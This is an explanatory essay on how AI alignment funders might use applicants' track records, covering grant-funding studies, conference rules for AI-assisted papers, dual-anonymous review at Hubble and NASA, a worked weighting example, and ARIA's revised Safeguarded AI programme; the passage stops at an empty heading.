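Grant money has longer-lasting effects. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line for an early-career grant from the Dutch Research Council. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so which side of the line an applicant landed on was close to chance. Over the next eight years, those just below the line won half as much grant money as those just above it, according to The Scientist's *Study*. By 2018, the narrow winners from the 2000–2008 rounds were also 50% more likely to be professors, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a press release about the research.

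Researchers have since repeated the comparison on 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, and found a much smaller effect. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners later won a more senior grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of rejected applicants. Near the funding line the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the overall gap reflected differences between applicants that existed before the decision. The grant itself seems to have added to the gap mainly by making winners more likely to apply again, not by making reviewers favour them. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a rejection, and reviewers scored earlier winners no higher than their quality justified. Bol and colleagues had also found that rejected applicants applied less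 often.

An earlier grant is therefore some evidence that an applicant is good, but mostly because an earlier committee saw qualities that the present one can check for itself. Bol has asked whether funders should count earlier funding as merit at all. A reasonable compromise is to ignore the grant and look at what the applicant did with it. Suppose two equally able people fall on either side of a funding cutoff. The winner hires two assistants and finishes six papers in four years, while the loser teaches full-time and finishes two. A reviewer who counts papers without considering what each person had to work with will think the winner is three times as productive.

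Giving rejected applicants extra credit for persistence would be equally wrong. Narrowly rejected people who apply again tend to have better-cited papers than those who narrowly won funding. The six-funder data suggest this is because rejected people are more likely to try again if their work is already going well. Some researchers have instead inferred that early failure makes scientists stronger.

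### What each kind of record is evidence of

Credential signals, such as a degree, an employer or a well-known referee, indicate an applicant's standing but aren't research output. Reviewers often see them on the same CV as the applicant's track record and form one impression from both, though the entries are relevant to different risks.

| What the reviewer sees | Bearing on execution risk | Bearing on method risk |
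|---|---|---|
| Similar work finished | Strong, if the applicant did the main part | Only through the results themselves |
| Skill in a nearby field | Strong for some tasks, none for others | Slight, unless the method comes from that field |
| General eminence | Moderate, partly because it attracts staff | Slight |
| An employer's name | Weak | Almost none |
| A referee's word | Strong, if the referee watched the work | Useful if it includes a technical reason |

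In Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, people who had done similar work before seemed to do better. A study of scientists who change direction supports this. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) summarises the study's finding as a decline in impact the further scientists move from their previous work. The evaluator praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want to publish might explain part of the decline, and that the study had paid too little attention to the benefits of changing direction.

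When an applicant comes from a nearby field, the reviewer can check which tasks in the plan the applicant has already done. A mathematician who proposes to prove a guarantee under simplifying assumptions and then test it on a real model has probably done many proofs of that kind but never run such a test. Identifying this gap is more informative than a general impression that the applicant is clever, and a funder can act on it by paying for an engineer.

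Scientists are often famous for one result. By Sinatra and colleagues' measure, a single very highly cited paper barely changes the estimate of a scientist's Q, which depends on sustained performance. A reviewer impressed by a famous discovery should therefore look at the applicant's other papers before raising the estimate of how well the applicant will carry out the project. The discovery should not change the reviewer's estimate of whether the proposed method will work.

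An employer's name is mainly evidence that the applicant passed a hiring process, perhaps for a different kind of job. It matters most when there is nothing else to look at, as with a researcher whose work at an AI company is confidential. In that case, a referee who worked with the applicant can provide evidence missing from the CV.

Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that computer scientists tend to write the most positive reference letter they can without lying, so the reader has to infer what the referee thinks. This is harder now that many letters seem to be AI-generated. One of his readers would ignore such a letter, assuming the referee didn't think the candidate worth the effort. That seems harsh on candidates, who don't choose how their referees write. A funder would do better to phone referees and ask which part of the project the applicant did, whether it finished on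 time, and what went wrong. In fields that list authors alphabetically, as Fortnow says his does, asking may be the only way to learn what the applicant contributed.

### Newcomers to alignment

Most of this evidence comes from people with long publication lists. According to Sinatra and colleagues, estimating Q to within 10% takes about 20 papers. A PhD student applying for a first alignment grant may have two papers, and an independent researcher may have none. The Alignment Project asks a whole team for five earlier outputs. In Sinatra's model, five papers by one person have a reliability of 0.53 if they are typical of that person's work, but applicants will list their better ones.

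A reviewer can learn more from reading a paper than from its citation count. Citation counts are even less informative for recent work. Reading three papers carefully might provide better evidence than counting twenty, though that depends on how well the reviewer reads.

Newcomers from other fields also face some extra suspicion. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed applications to every PhD programme at a large research university from 2013 to 2023. Applicants who wanted to change discipline had lower grades and test scores, but even among people with the same grades and scores, they were 1.3 percentage points less likely to get in. The admissions committees may have had good reasons, since grades in physics don't show whether someone can do biology. The gap is small, but these applicants were at the start of their training, when changing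 field should be easiest.

The same caution could do more damage in alignment. The field is young, so a rule favouring people with alignment results favours whoever entered it a few years ago, and its open theoretical problems need skills that are more common in mathematics and physics departments. The Long-Term Future Fund sensibly judged a physicist's earlier work by the standards of physics. UK AISI's preference for people who had already delivered work in the field could put applicants from other fields at a disadvantage.

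Forum posts deserve more weight than a conventional panel would give them. A series of dated posts shows what someone believed two years ago and how they responded when a commenter found a mistake, which a published paper usually doesn't. Posts are limited evidence that an applicant can carry out a project, because finishing an essay is much easier than finishing an eighteen-month experiment. But if the applicant has several times correctly predicted which approaches would fail, the posts give a reviewer some direct evidence of their judgement about methods, which almost no other kind of record provides. A post's popularity is much weaker evidence, for the same reasons that citations are.

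Nobody has much of a record of long alignment projects, because few have ended. Finishing four short experiments shows that a researcher can finish short experiments, but not that they can run a three-year programme. That also takes hiring, patience with negative results, and a willingness to drop an idea, none of which is visible in a four-month project.

Fellowships could supply better evidence. A mentor who has watched someone work for four months knows a lot about how they carry out a plan, and a programme that takes several cohorts a year can track what happens to them. But a high proportion of successful graduates wouldn't show that the selectors chose well. The training may have helped, and so may the fellowship's name on a CV, as HHMI's name did for its little-known winners. To separate these effects from good selection, a programme would have to follow the applicants it narrowly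 rejected and those it narrowly accepted, as Bol and colleagues did. One round has too few applicants near the cutoff for this. Even with about 1,700, the six-funder analysis was too small to confirm a two-point difference, so AI safety fellowships would need to pool their records and look for larger effects.

### What a paper is worth when AI can write it

A record helps a reviewer only if it separates people who can do the work from people who can't. To use invented numbers, suppose half the applicants for a grant could carry out the project. Of these, 80% have a good relevant paper, compared with 20% of the others. An applicant with such a paper then has an 80% chance of being capable. If AI helps everyone write papers and the proportions rise to 95% and 75%, that chance falls to 56%. This is true even if all the papers are excellent, because the calculation depends only on how common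 they are in each group.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives as the reason that people can now use AI to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers listed each author by name, limited each person to five submissions, made every submission public, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it.

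STOC had hidden authors' names since 2023 but reversed that policy. One reason was that authors should be willing to stand behind their work, and another was that a video would reveal the author anyway. ICLR kept its reviews double-blind for 2027, but its new submission policies use authors' records to limit how many papers they can submit. Most people may submit up to 20, while someone who has never published at a major AI conference may submit one, even if they are a mathematician with forty good papers elsewhere. Using records to ration reviewers' time is easier to defend than using them to judge quality, but a grantmaker who copied the rule would put the heaviest restriction on the newcomers that alignment funders say they want.

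Limiting how many papers each person can submit hasn't kept submissions to STOC down. The two previous conferences each had about 800, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. A cap of five papers per person can't do much when more people are submitting one or two each.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that the video should give evidence of the authors' understanding. It has to last 20 to 30 minutes, and a visible human author has to present it, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and 1,665 videos of 25 minutes would take almost 700 hours. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

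That last rule is risky. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the long-running theory blog Computational Complexity, supports the video as a check that at least one author understands the paper, but raises the concern that it will hurt people whose first language isn't English and introduce unconscious bias. A prepared talk is also a weak test, because the speaker can learn a script that AI wrote, and on a paper with six authors only one has to understand it. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, and has presented the rules as an experiment that it may change.

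Live questions are harder to prepare for. In 2026, a group of theory faculty quoted by Fortnow asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before. They suggest longer technical interviews or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and answers questions. In the example above, suppose 85% of capable applicants and 30% of the others can answer detailed questions about their paper. An applicant who has the paper and passes the interview then has a 78% chance of being capable, almost the same as an applicant with the paper alone had before.

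A team doing alignment theory needs to understand the research even if AI does the work. Often no experiment will expose a mistake, so someone on the team has to notice when a plausible argument rests on a false assumption. An interview tests this ability fairly directly. It can also inform the estimate of method risk, since a good answer to a technical objection is evidence about the method no matter who gives it. Fortnow asks whether committees are now rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. For some grants that would be fine, because if a team can reliably get a working software tool out of a model, the funder gets the tool.

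Asking applicants to disclose their use of AI takes less work than interviewing them but won't replace the interview. Fortnow points out that once committees judge people by these statements, people will word them carefully, perhaps misleadingly. He also suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, but suspects university departments would feel uneasy about it. Human interviews are practical for an alignment fund after a first cut. Half an hour with each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams would take about 50 hours, compared with 400 for all 800 applicants. The teams' research sponsors must already have had a good idea of who understood their own proposal, but UK AISI kept the sponsors off the panel.

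Funders could also tell applicants now which parts of a record will count. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a PhD student in applied mathematics at Cornell, asks hiring committees to use this year's job listings to name the activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves, and then to reward those activities. An alignment fund might list finding errors in other people's arguments, or choosing a problem that later turned out to matter.

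The theory faculty lets candidates submit any number of works from before July 2026, presumably because older papers are better evidence of what candidates could do themselves. Someone who starts research in 2027 can never acquire that evidence. A funder that adopts this rule should therefore interview people without an older record before rejecting them, or it will end up choosing mostly among those who entered research before AI could do so much of it.

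## Scoring the idea before showing who wrote it

A funder can use an applicant's record without letting it influence the whole review. Reviewers first score the idea without knowing whose it is, then learn the names and judge whether the team can do the work. Reviewers for the Hubble Space Telescope have worked this way since 2018.

### How Hubble's reviewers choose

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) decides which astronomers may use Hubble, and grants about one request in five. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) reports that from 2001 to 2012, 23.5% of proposals led by men succeeded, compared with 18.6% of those led by women. In 2017 the social scientists Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk sat in on the panels. They found no clear gender gap in reviewers' grades before the panels met, but the usual gap in the final results. Almost half of the panel discussions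 included talk about people that drew attention away from the science, according to Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review*.

STScI therefore asked applicants for two documents, according to its *HST Cycle 26 Anonymous Proposal Reviews*. The first was the scientific case, in which applicants described their own earlier papers in the third person and cited their unpublished data as a private communication. The second described the team and its expertise in at most one page.

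*HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, 2026) describes the current procedure. Four or five reviewers grade each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 on its importance within its subfield, its importance to the rest of astronomy, and its suitability and feasibility. STScI averages the grades and drops the weaker proposals. A panel discusses the rest without seeing their average grades, then grades them again and agrees on a ranking. Some of the smallest requests skip the discussion. Reviewers must assume the team can do the work, and an STScI scientist can stop any discussion that turns to the applicants.

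After STScI freezes the ranking, the panel learns who wrote the proposals it has recommended. Members spend about 20 minutes reading the team statements (Jones 2026, *HST Cycle 34*). By consensus, they can recommend disqualifying a team that clearly lacks the necessary expertise, but must justify this in detail. They can't move a proposal up the ranking or give a disqualified team's observing time to someone else, so nobody can help a favourite by finding fault with a rival. STScI's director makes the final decision.

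Jones reports that no proposal has been removed at this stage in eight years. One explanation is that people who can write an excellent Hubble proposal can nearly always carry it out. STScI's staff help them plan the observations, the telescope takes the data, and an archive supplies them ready for most scientific uses. Another explanation is that the check is too weak to catch much. Jones tells panels to look only for extreme outliers, and neither inexperience with Hubble data nor a failure to publish earlier data counts as a compelling deficiency. Peeples adds that the check exists partly to ease astronomers' worries about anonymous review.

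An alignment fund would need a stricter check because its grantees have to run their own experiments, and a well-written plan is weaker evidence of competence now that AI can produce one.

### What changed after 2018

In the first anonymous round, women won 12 of the 138 awards they applied for (8.7%) and men 28 of 351 (8.0%). A year earlier, women had succeeded with 13% of their medium and large proposals and men with 24%. Reid calls the new result encouraging but warns against drawing broad conclusions from an unusual round. If one award had gone to a man instead of a woman, men would again have had the higher success rate. But according to Berkowitz, the gap was still only about one percentage point after three anonymous rounds, compared with about five before anonymous review.

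*Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) is the most detailed analysis, covering 15,545 applications. The gap between men and women roughly halved after STScI began hiding names. But only the last of the five later rounds was fully anonymous. In the others, STScI took smaller steps, such as replacing first names with initials or listing the team alphabetically. Reid told Berkowitz that removing the lead investigator's name from the list of team members had changed nothing. It is therefore hard to tell how much full anonymity contributed.

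The most important change for an alignment fund is that first-time lead investigators rose from about 5% of those who won Hubble observing time to about 30% after review became anonymous. *Hubble Cycle 33 Proposal Selection* (Watkins and Hamanowicz, 2025) reports that they were 41 of the 136 winners in 2025. Part of the increase may have come from more newcomers applying, since these figures are shares of the winners, not success rates. Junior astronomers had told STScI that anonymous review might encourage them to lead proposals. A funder that wants new people would welcome either more applications from newcomers or a higher success rate among them, but only a higher success rate would suggest that reviewers had been undervaluing newcomers' ideas.

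NASA has since adopted the method for most of its science grants. NASA's *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* compares about 4,500 earlier proposals submitted to three programmes with about 1,000 anonymised ones. Success rates hardly changed for research universities, but more than doubled for smaller universities and colleges that seldom apply. Of the more than 800 reviewers who answered a survey, 80% thought the procedure had improved the review. They may have been right, but reviewers can't tell from a panel meeting whether they picked better projects.

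These figures don't show whether Hubble now produces better science. Berkowitz notes that publication records will eventually show whether the teams deliver what they promised. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence for the method is limited to who gets observing time and how panels talk.

### Good enough, or better than the others

A funder has to decide how finely reviewers should grade the team once they see it. Under NASA's *Standards for Dual-Anonymous Peer Review* (2023), panels normally choose between "uniquely qualified", "qualified" and "not qualified", and NASA expects the vast majority of teams to be qualified. The panel has to justify either of the other grades in writing, and it can't change its grade for the science after seeing the team. It sees team documents only for proposals with a reasonable chance of selection, so that the other teams can stay anonymous if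 they apply again.

NASA allows a stricter check for programmes whose success depends unusually heavily on equipment or institutional support. Panels then decide whether the team and its resources exceed, meet or fall short of what the project needs. Before the review, officials must write down how much this grade will count. They can also recommend funding a proposal on condition that the team corrects a weakness. Both rules would suit an alignment fund, since many promising applicants will lack one skill that a collaborator could supply.

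NIH took a different approach in 2025 and left the names visible. Its reviewers used to give separate scores for a project's significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment (mainly the institution). For most research project grants with deadlines on or after 25 January 2025, they give only two scores from 1 to 9, one for the importance of the research and one for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and institution, but they judge whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the proposed project and explain what is missing if they are not.

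Under these criteria, a Nobel laureate and a competent unknown can receive the same verdict on expertise. But reviewers know who applied when they score the rigour of the plan, and they still give an overall score that takes everything into account, so a famous name can still raise the scores for the idea. The NIH redaction experiment hid names but didn't change the question reviewers answered about the team, so it can't show what effect the new criteria will have.

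A pass mark also discards information. If one team has a 0.9 chance of carrying out a plan and another has a 0.6 chance, reviewers could reasonably call both sufficient, even though the project is one and a half times as feasible with the first team. This loss is small if nearly all applicants run established laboratories. Applicants' experience varies much more in alignment, so reviewers should estimate each team's chance of carrying out the plan as well as give a verdict.

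A natural experiment in Canada suggests that what reviewers are asked to judge can affect the outcome even when they know applicants' names. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research split its grants into two programmes. Reviewers in one focused on the proposed science, while those in the other focused on the scientist, including leadership, productivity and the significance of earlier contributions. Witteman and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 24,000 applications. According to Johnson and Kirk, they found that women did as well as men when reviewers judged the science, but worse when they judged the scientist.

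Applicants chose which programme to enter, so the differences between women and men may not have been the same in both. The comparison also doesn't show which programme picked better research. Reviewers who assessed the scientist may have been biased against women, or they may have accurately judged records that were thinner because of earlier disadvantages. In either case, judging the person instead of the project would carry past inequalities into the next round of grants.

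### Do reviewers change their minds when they see the names?

Hubble's panels can't revise their grades after learning who applied. ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, tried a looser rule in 2023. Reviewers saw the authors' names as soon as they submitted a review, and could then edit it. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, examined 451 reviews, leaving out those where the reviewer might have been swayed by seeing someone else's review.

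Reviewers changed the overall score in 32 of the 451 reviews (7.1%) after seeing the authors' names. The changes had almost no relation to the rank of the authors' institutions (a correlation of 0.02). The 7.1% probably overstates the effect of the names, because reviewers who already knew who the authors were still changed 5.5% of their scores. Those who had no idea changed 7.5%, and the difference of two percentage points could easily be chance.

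Reviewers also changed their stated expertise in 3.8% of reviews, and the names may have influenced these changes. They tended to claim more expertise after praising a paper from a leading institution or criticising one from a lower-ranked institution, and less in the opposite cases. The correlation was weak (0.12) but statistically significant. If a funder gives more weight to confident reviewers, prestige could affect its decisions through these changes, so it should freeze confidence ratings along with scores.

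ITCS had told reviewers that someone would analyse their changes, which may have discouraged them from making any. Shah also had no record of changes to the written reviews or of the committee's discussions, where names could have mattered more. A proof is also easier to judge than a plan when the reviewer doesn't know who wrote it. When Solans-Domènech and colleagues revealed the applicants' identities to reviewers of medical grant proposals, the reviewers changed 18.5% of their assessments.

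Reviewers may also change few scores because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust a first estimate too little after learning more. If so, showing them who wrote a proposal only after they score it protects their scores from prestige, but also keeps them from giving enough weight to a track record that should change their minds.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which 108 computer science researchers reviewed the same invented paper about a tool for spotting untrustworthy products online. Half saw an animated graph with a strong result. The others saw only its first frame, in which the tool barely helped. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise the scores.

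| Average score | Before seeing the full graph | After seeing it | Reviewers who saw it from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Evidence (1–4) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Reviewers fully corrected their evidence scores and, on average, closed about three-quarters of the gap in the overall score, from 0.5 points to 0.13. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring, but overall scores varied more than they had expected, and the trial was too small to settle whether reviewers anchored. The margin of error on the remaining gap was almost 0.6 points, so the overall scores are compatible both with no anchoring and with reviewers barely changing their scores.

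The result for the evidence score is clearer. It suggests that reviewers will revise a specific judgement when a new fact bears directly on it, but an applicant's name bears less directly on any one judgement. The reviewers in this trial also revised in private, whereas panel members may defend a position they have already taken in front of colleagues.

Asking for two separate scores is better than relying on reviewers to adjust one overall score by the right amount. One respondent to ITCS's survey suggested having reviewers score the quality and novelty of the result separately from their confidence that it is correct, and letting them change only the confidence score after seeing the names. Similarly, a grant reviewer could keep the estimate for the method unchanged and add a separate one for the team. The funder then has to decide how to combine the two.

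### How much should the record count?

Suppose that the quality of proposals has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A reviewer's score for an anonymous idea is its quality plus a random error with variance 1. The applicant's record, on the same scale, is the quality plus an independent error with variance 3, so it is real evidence but much noisier. The best estimate weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. What the funder knows about proposals in general also has a precision of 1, because their quality has a variance of 1. Then

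weight of the idea score = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.43

weight of the record = (1/3) / (1 + 1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.14

The estimated quality is 0.43 times the idea score plus 0.14 times the record. The weights add up to less than 1 because both are noisy evidence, and a proposal that looks exceptional is usually closer to average than it seems.

Now suppose that the reviewer sees the name first and unintentionally adds 0.3 of the record to the idea score. The funder doesn't know this and uses the same weights. The record now counts twice:

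0.14 + 0.43 × 0.3 ≈ 0.27

That is nearly double its proper weight. If the funder knew the figure was 0.3, it could subtract the extra, but the figure will differ between reviewers, and they can't report their own.

The error is worse when the record comes from a distant field and is less informative about the proposal. If the record's error variance is 9, its proper weight falls to (1/9) / (1 + 1 + 1/9), or about 0.05, while the idea's weight rises slightly to 0.47. If a reviewer is just as impressed as before and again adds 0.3 of the record to the idea's score, the record's total weight becomes about 0.19, almost four times what it should be.

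The same assumptions show how well each procedure would rank proposals. The table gives the correlation between the final estimate and the true quality.

| Procedure | Relevant record (error variance 3) | Distant record (error variance 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never see the record | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reviewers score the idea first, then the funder adds the record | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Reviewers see the name first, and the record counts twice | 0.74 | 0.66 |

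Scoring the idea first does best in both columns, though not by much. Reviewers who overrate a relevant record still do slightly better than reviewers who never see it, but those who overrate a distant record do worse, and the funder would do better with full anonymity. Records vary greatly in value, so the funder should set a separate weight for each kind before reading the applications.

These weights also depend on how well reviewers judge ideas. An error variance of 1 corresponds to a reliability of 0.5. In the TASTE illustration, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.24, or an error variance of about 3.2. The idea score and a relevant record should then each get a weight of about 0.2. A funder with few good reviewers therefore has more reason to use a relevant record, and the noise in records doesn't justify ignoring it.

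### A newcomer's theorem

Suppose a probability theorist has published twelve papers on random processes and none on AI. She asks an alignment fund for £300,000 over 18 months. She plans to prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a particular training method cannot produce a model that behaves well only during testing. She would then check the prediction on small neural networks.

The fund asks her for two documents. The anonymous one states the theorem, sketches the argument, identifies the step she hasn't yet proved, and describes the experiment, timetable and budget. The other names each team member and lists their tasks and the similar work they have finished.

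Three reviewers read the anonymous document and separately estimate the chance that the method can work at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.2. They agree on a 0.5 chance that the result would arrive in time if a team carried out the plan. Each writes down the main reason for doubt. The fund freezes these estimates and ranks the proposals by what they would be worth if a competent team did the work. It then opens the second document only for proposals near or above the funding line, including hers.

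Reviewers now judge the tasks one by one. If the method can work, they give her a 0.7 chance of completing the proof, because it resembles her earlier work. They give the team only a 0.4 chance of getting the experiments right, because nobody on it has trained a neural network. The chance of doing both is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so

feasibility = 0.2 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

They think an experienced engineer would raise the 0.4 to 0.8, doubling the project's feasibility to 5.6%. The fund offers her the grant on condition that she hires one, much as NASA officials can ask a team to correct a weakness.

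If the reviewers had seen her CV first, they might have taken the lack of AI papers as a sign that the idea was naive and put the method's chance of working at 0.1. Feasibility would then have been 2.8% even with the engineer, and the proposal might have ranked too low for anyone to suggest hiring one. Her papers are relevant mostly to whether she can finish the proof. They come from a distant field, so they are weak evidence about whether this method will work on neural networks and should hardly change the 0.2.

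Reviewers might still learn something about the method after they see her name. For example, she might answer their main objection in an interview, or fail to. The fund should let them revise the 0.2 if they write down a technical reason like this, and it should keep both estimates. After enough projects have ended, it can check whether the revised estimates were more accurate than the originals.

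### Work, recognition and conflicts of interest

Preparing two documents is more work for applicants, who have to rewrite old text and remove their names from budgets and file metadata. Evans (2021) reports in *Dual-Anonymous Peer Review at NASA* that 10–15% of proposals contained minor anonymity slips, but NASA had rejected only one for a serious breach. Of the 833 proposals that Hubble received in 2025, STScI disqualified five for breaking the anonymity rules and 20 for exceeding the page limit. Because applicants anonymise their own proposals, the funder avoids the hours of redaction that NIH needed for each application in its experiment.

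Conflicts of interest are harder to handle when reviewers don't know who applied. A reviewer may unknowingly judge a close friend or a rival, and many commenters on the ITCS review complained about this. Someone on the funder's staff who knows the names has to check for conflicts before assigning proposals. Under NASA's rules, a reviewer who later suspects a conflict tells an official without telling the panel. The official removes the reviewer if the guess is right and there is a conflict, but never confirms who the applicants are. Removal does reveal that the guess was right, but by then the reviewer no longer has a say. In a field as small as alignment, staff would have to make these checks often and might run short of reviewers.

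Some applicants will be recognisable however carefully they write. At ITCS, where authors could post their papers online, reviewers had no idea who had written the paper in 56% of the reviews Shah analysed. They knew in 24% and had a reasonable guess in the rest. STScI doesn't penalise applicants whose work is so specialised that reviewers can tell whose it is, if they follow the rules. NASA argues that the method works without perfect secrecy, because a proposal written without reference to its authors keeps the discussion on the science.

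That argument is reasonable for a panel. A member who recognises the applicant can't use the applicant's reputation to persuade the others, and has to find a reason in the proposal. But that member can still privately give a higher grade. The argument also hardly applies to a fund where one manager decides, because there is no discussion. A manager who recognises the applicant can at least write down an estimate for the method, with reasons, before opening the team document. A colleague who doesn't know the applicant can then check whether the reasons support the estimate.

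When STScI consulted astronomers, senior men were more likely to object that they would be unable to discuss their earlier work. The rules let them cite all of it in the third person, so they lose less than they feared. They do have to spell out more details, which a NASA programme manager told Berkowitz reviewers might once have forgiven a scientist they knew for omitting. Unpublished results are a more serious problem, because reviewers have little reason to trust a theorem cited only as a private communication. An alignment fund should ask for the proof itself, without a name on it.

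Some proposals can't be separated from their authors, such as a request to found an institute or an application for a fellowship that supports a promising person without a fixed project. With an institute, a funder can still ask outside reviewers to judge, without names, the one or two research directions that the founders describe in most detail. If those reviewers give the methods a much lower chance of working than the funder's own staff do, the staff should be able to say which technical fact explains the difference. If they can't, their estimate probably includes some of their confidence in the founders.

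## Funding in stages while AI progress changes what is feasible

AI can change a great deal during a three-year project, so a reviewer's initial estimate of the project's feasibility may become outdated. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, cancelled the largest planned award in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because it expected general AI models to supply much of what the award was meant to fund.

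### ARIA's plan and its cancelled award

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued that testing gives little assurance that an AI system is safe, because testers can try only a few of the situations it will meet. He wanted a proof that covered a whole family of situations, and proposed a safeguard called a gatekeeper to provide one. Experts, helped by AI, would write a mathematical model of a system such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. A powerful AI would then produce a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the chance of breaking the specification was below a set limit. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

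Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each of them a common doubt to answer.

| Area in the 2024 plan | Doubt it had to answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | Cancelled |
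| Applications | Nobody would use such AI even if it existed | Redirected to cybersecurity |

ARIA set aside £18 million for machine learning, as a single award to a nonprofit. Under its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Other teams could also enter the second round, and ARIA warned that it might fund nobody.

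Second-round applicants had to choose a measure of progress for each technical objective and record how well off-the-shelf AI already did on it. They then had to predict how the measure would change over two years, allowing for both general AI progress and their own work. This is a good way to ask about timing risk because it shows how much the grant would add. The first stage paid only for planning. It could reveal a weak team or a confused proposal, but it did not test whether the method worked.

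In an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, ARIA announced that it had stopped the selection. Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. He had come to think that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because many of the capabilities it wanted would "come online soon by default". When he mentioned this to colleagues, the chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple admitted it hadn't occurred to him that they could stop so close to the application deadline. The chief executive agreed to the decision in a single call.

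ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, yet the person running the programme needed a colleague to point out that he could end the competition. A funder can make that decision easier by writing down beforehand what would lead it to stop, such as a public model reaching a stated score on the applicants' own measures. This would also be fairer to applicants, since any team that had prepared a bid without first-stage money had its work wasted when ARIA ended the competition.

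### What replaced it

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and other work produced by AI. In 2026 it also dropped the planned second phase of the applications area. Nine teams were working in that area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

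The programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the reason for the decision. Dalrymple's team had wanted to show that AI could reach users through a much safer channel than a general chatbot. This depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA concluded AI progress had falsified. The decision therefore had little to do with how well the nine teams had done, although the usual purpose of a first stage is to judge the teams.

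Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She redirected the programme towards making society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in December 2027.

ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams to build important software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Projects run in eight-week cycles. A team builds for six weeks, an independent group attacks the result for a week, and in the last week the team chooses its next target with ARIA. Teams therefore spend only three-quarters of their time building, but no target can be more than two months out of date.

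By late November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight projects and committed £22 million to them. In early December, the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme still invited applications. ARIA reviewed these every quarter but did not promise an award in any quarter.

### What the first judgement got right and wrong

Dalrymple was right that AI would become good at finding proofs, and that a small trusted checker would let people use those proofs safely. The cybersecurity projects depend on both. People once needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code. ARIA cites a later benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing code with proofs. The benchmark tasks are much simpler than verifying an operating system, but the models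 had no special training for them.

His main mistake was about timing. The machine learning work became less necessary without becoming harder, so the mistake does not show that the plan was too ambitious. If anything, this part was more feasible than ARIA had thought, and a grant for it was worth less.

Two other failed assumptions were about how valuable success would be. Dalrymple had hoped that AI developers would agree to use powerful AI only with such guarantees if the approach could make this safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He had also hoped that dangerous models might stay off the open market. Mathematicians reviewing the theory would have had no special insight into either question.

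It is too early to say whether ARIA was right to cancel the award. The best evidence that general models can replace a specialist team comes from proofs about software, and ARIA has since moved to software. But the £18 million would also have paid for research on turning scientific knowledge into reliable models of the physical world, and on training controllers that come with guarantees. If general models turn out to be bad at these tasks, ARIA will have cancelled its main project on them. Still, Dalrymple had separated the three doubts and left the largest award until late, so ARIA could drop one area and keep the others without losing much.

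### When AI makes slow theory feasible

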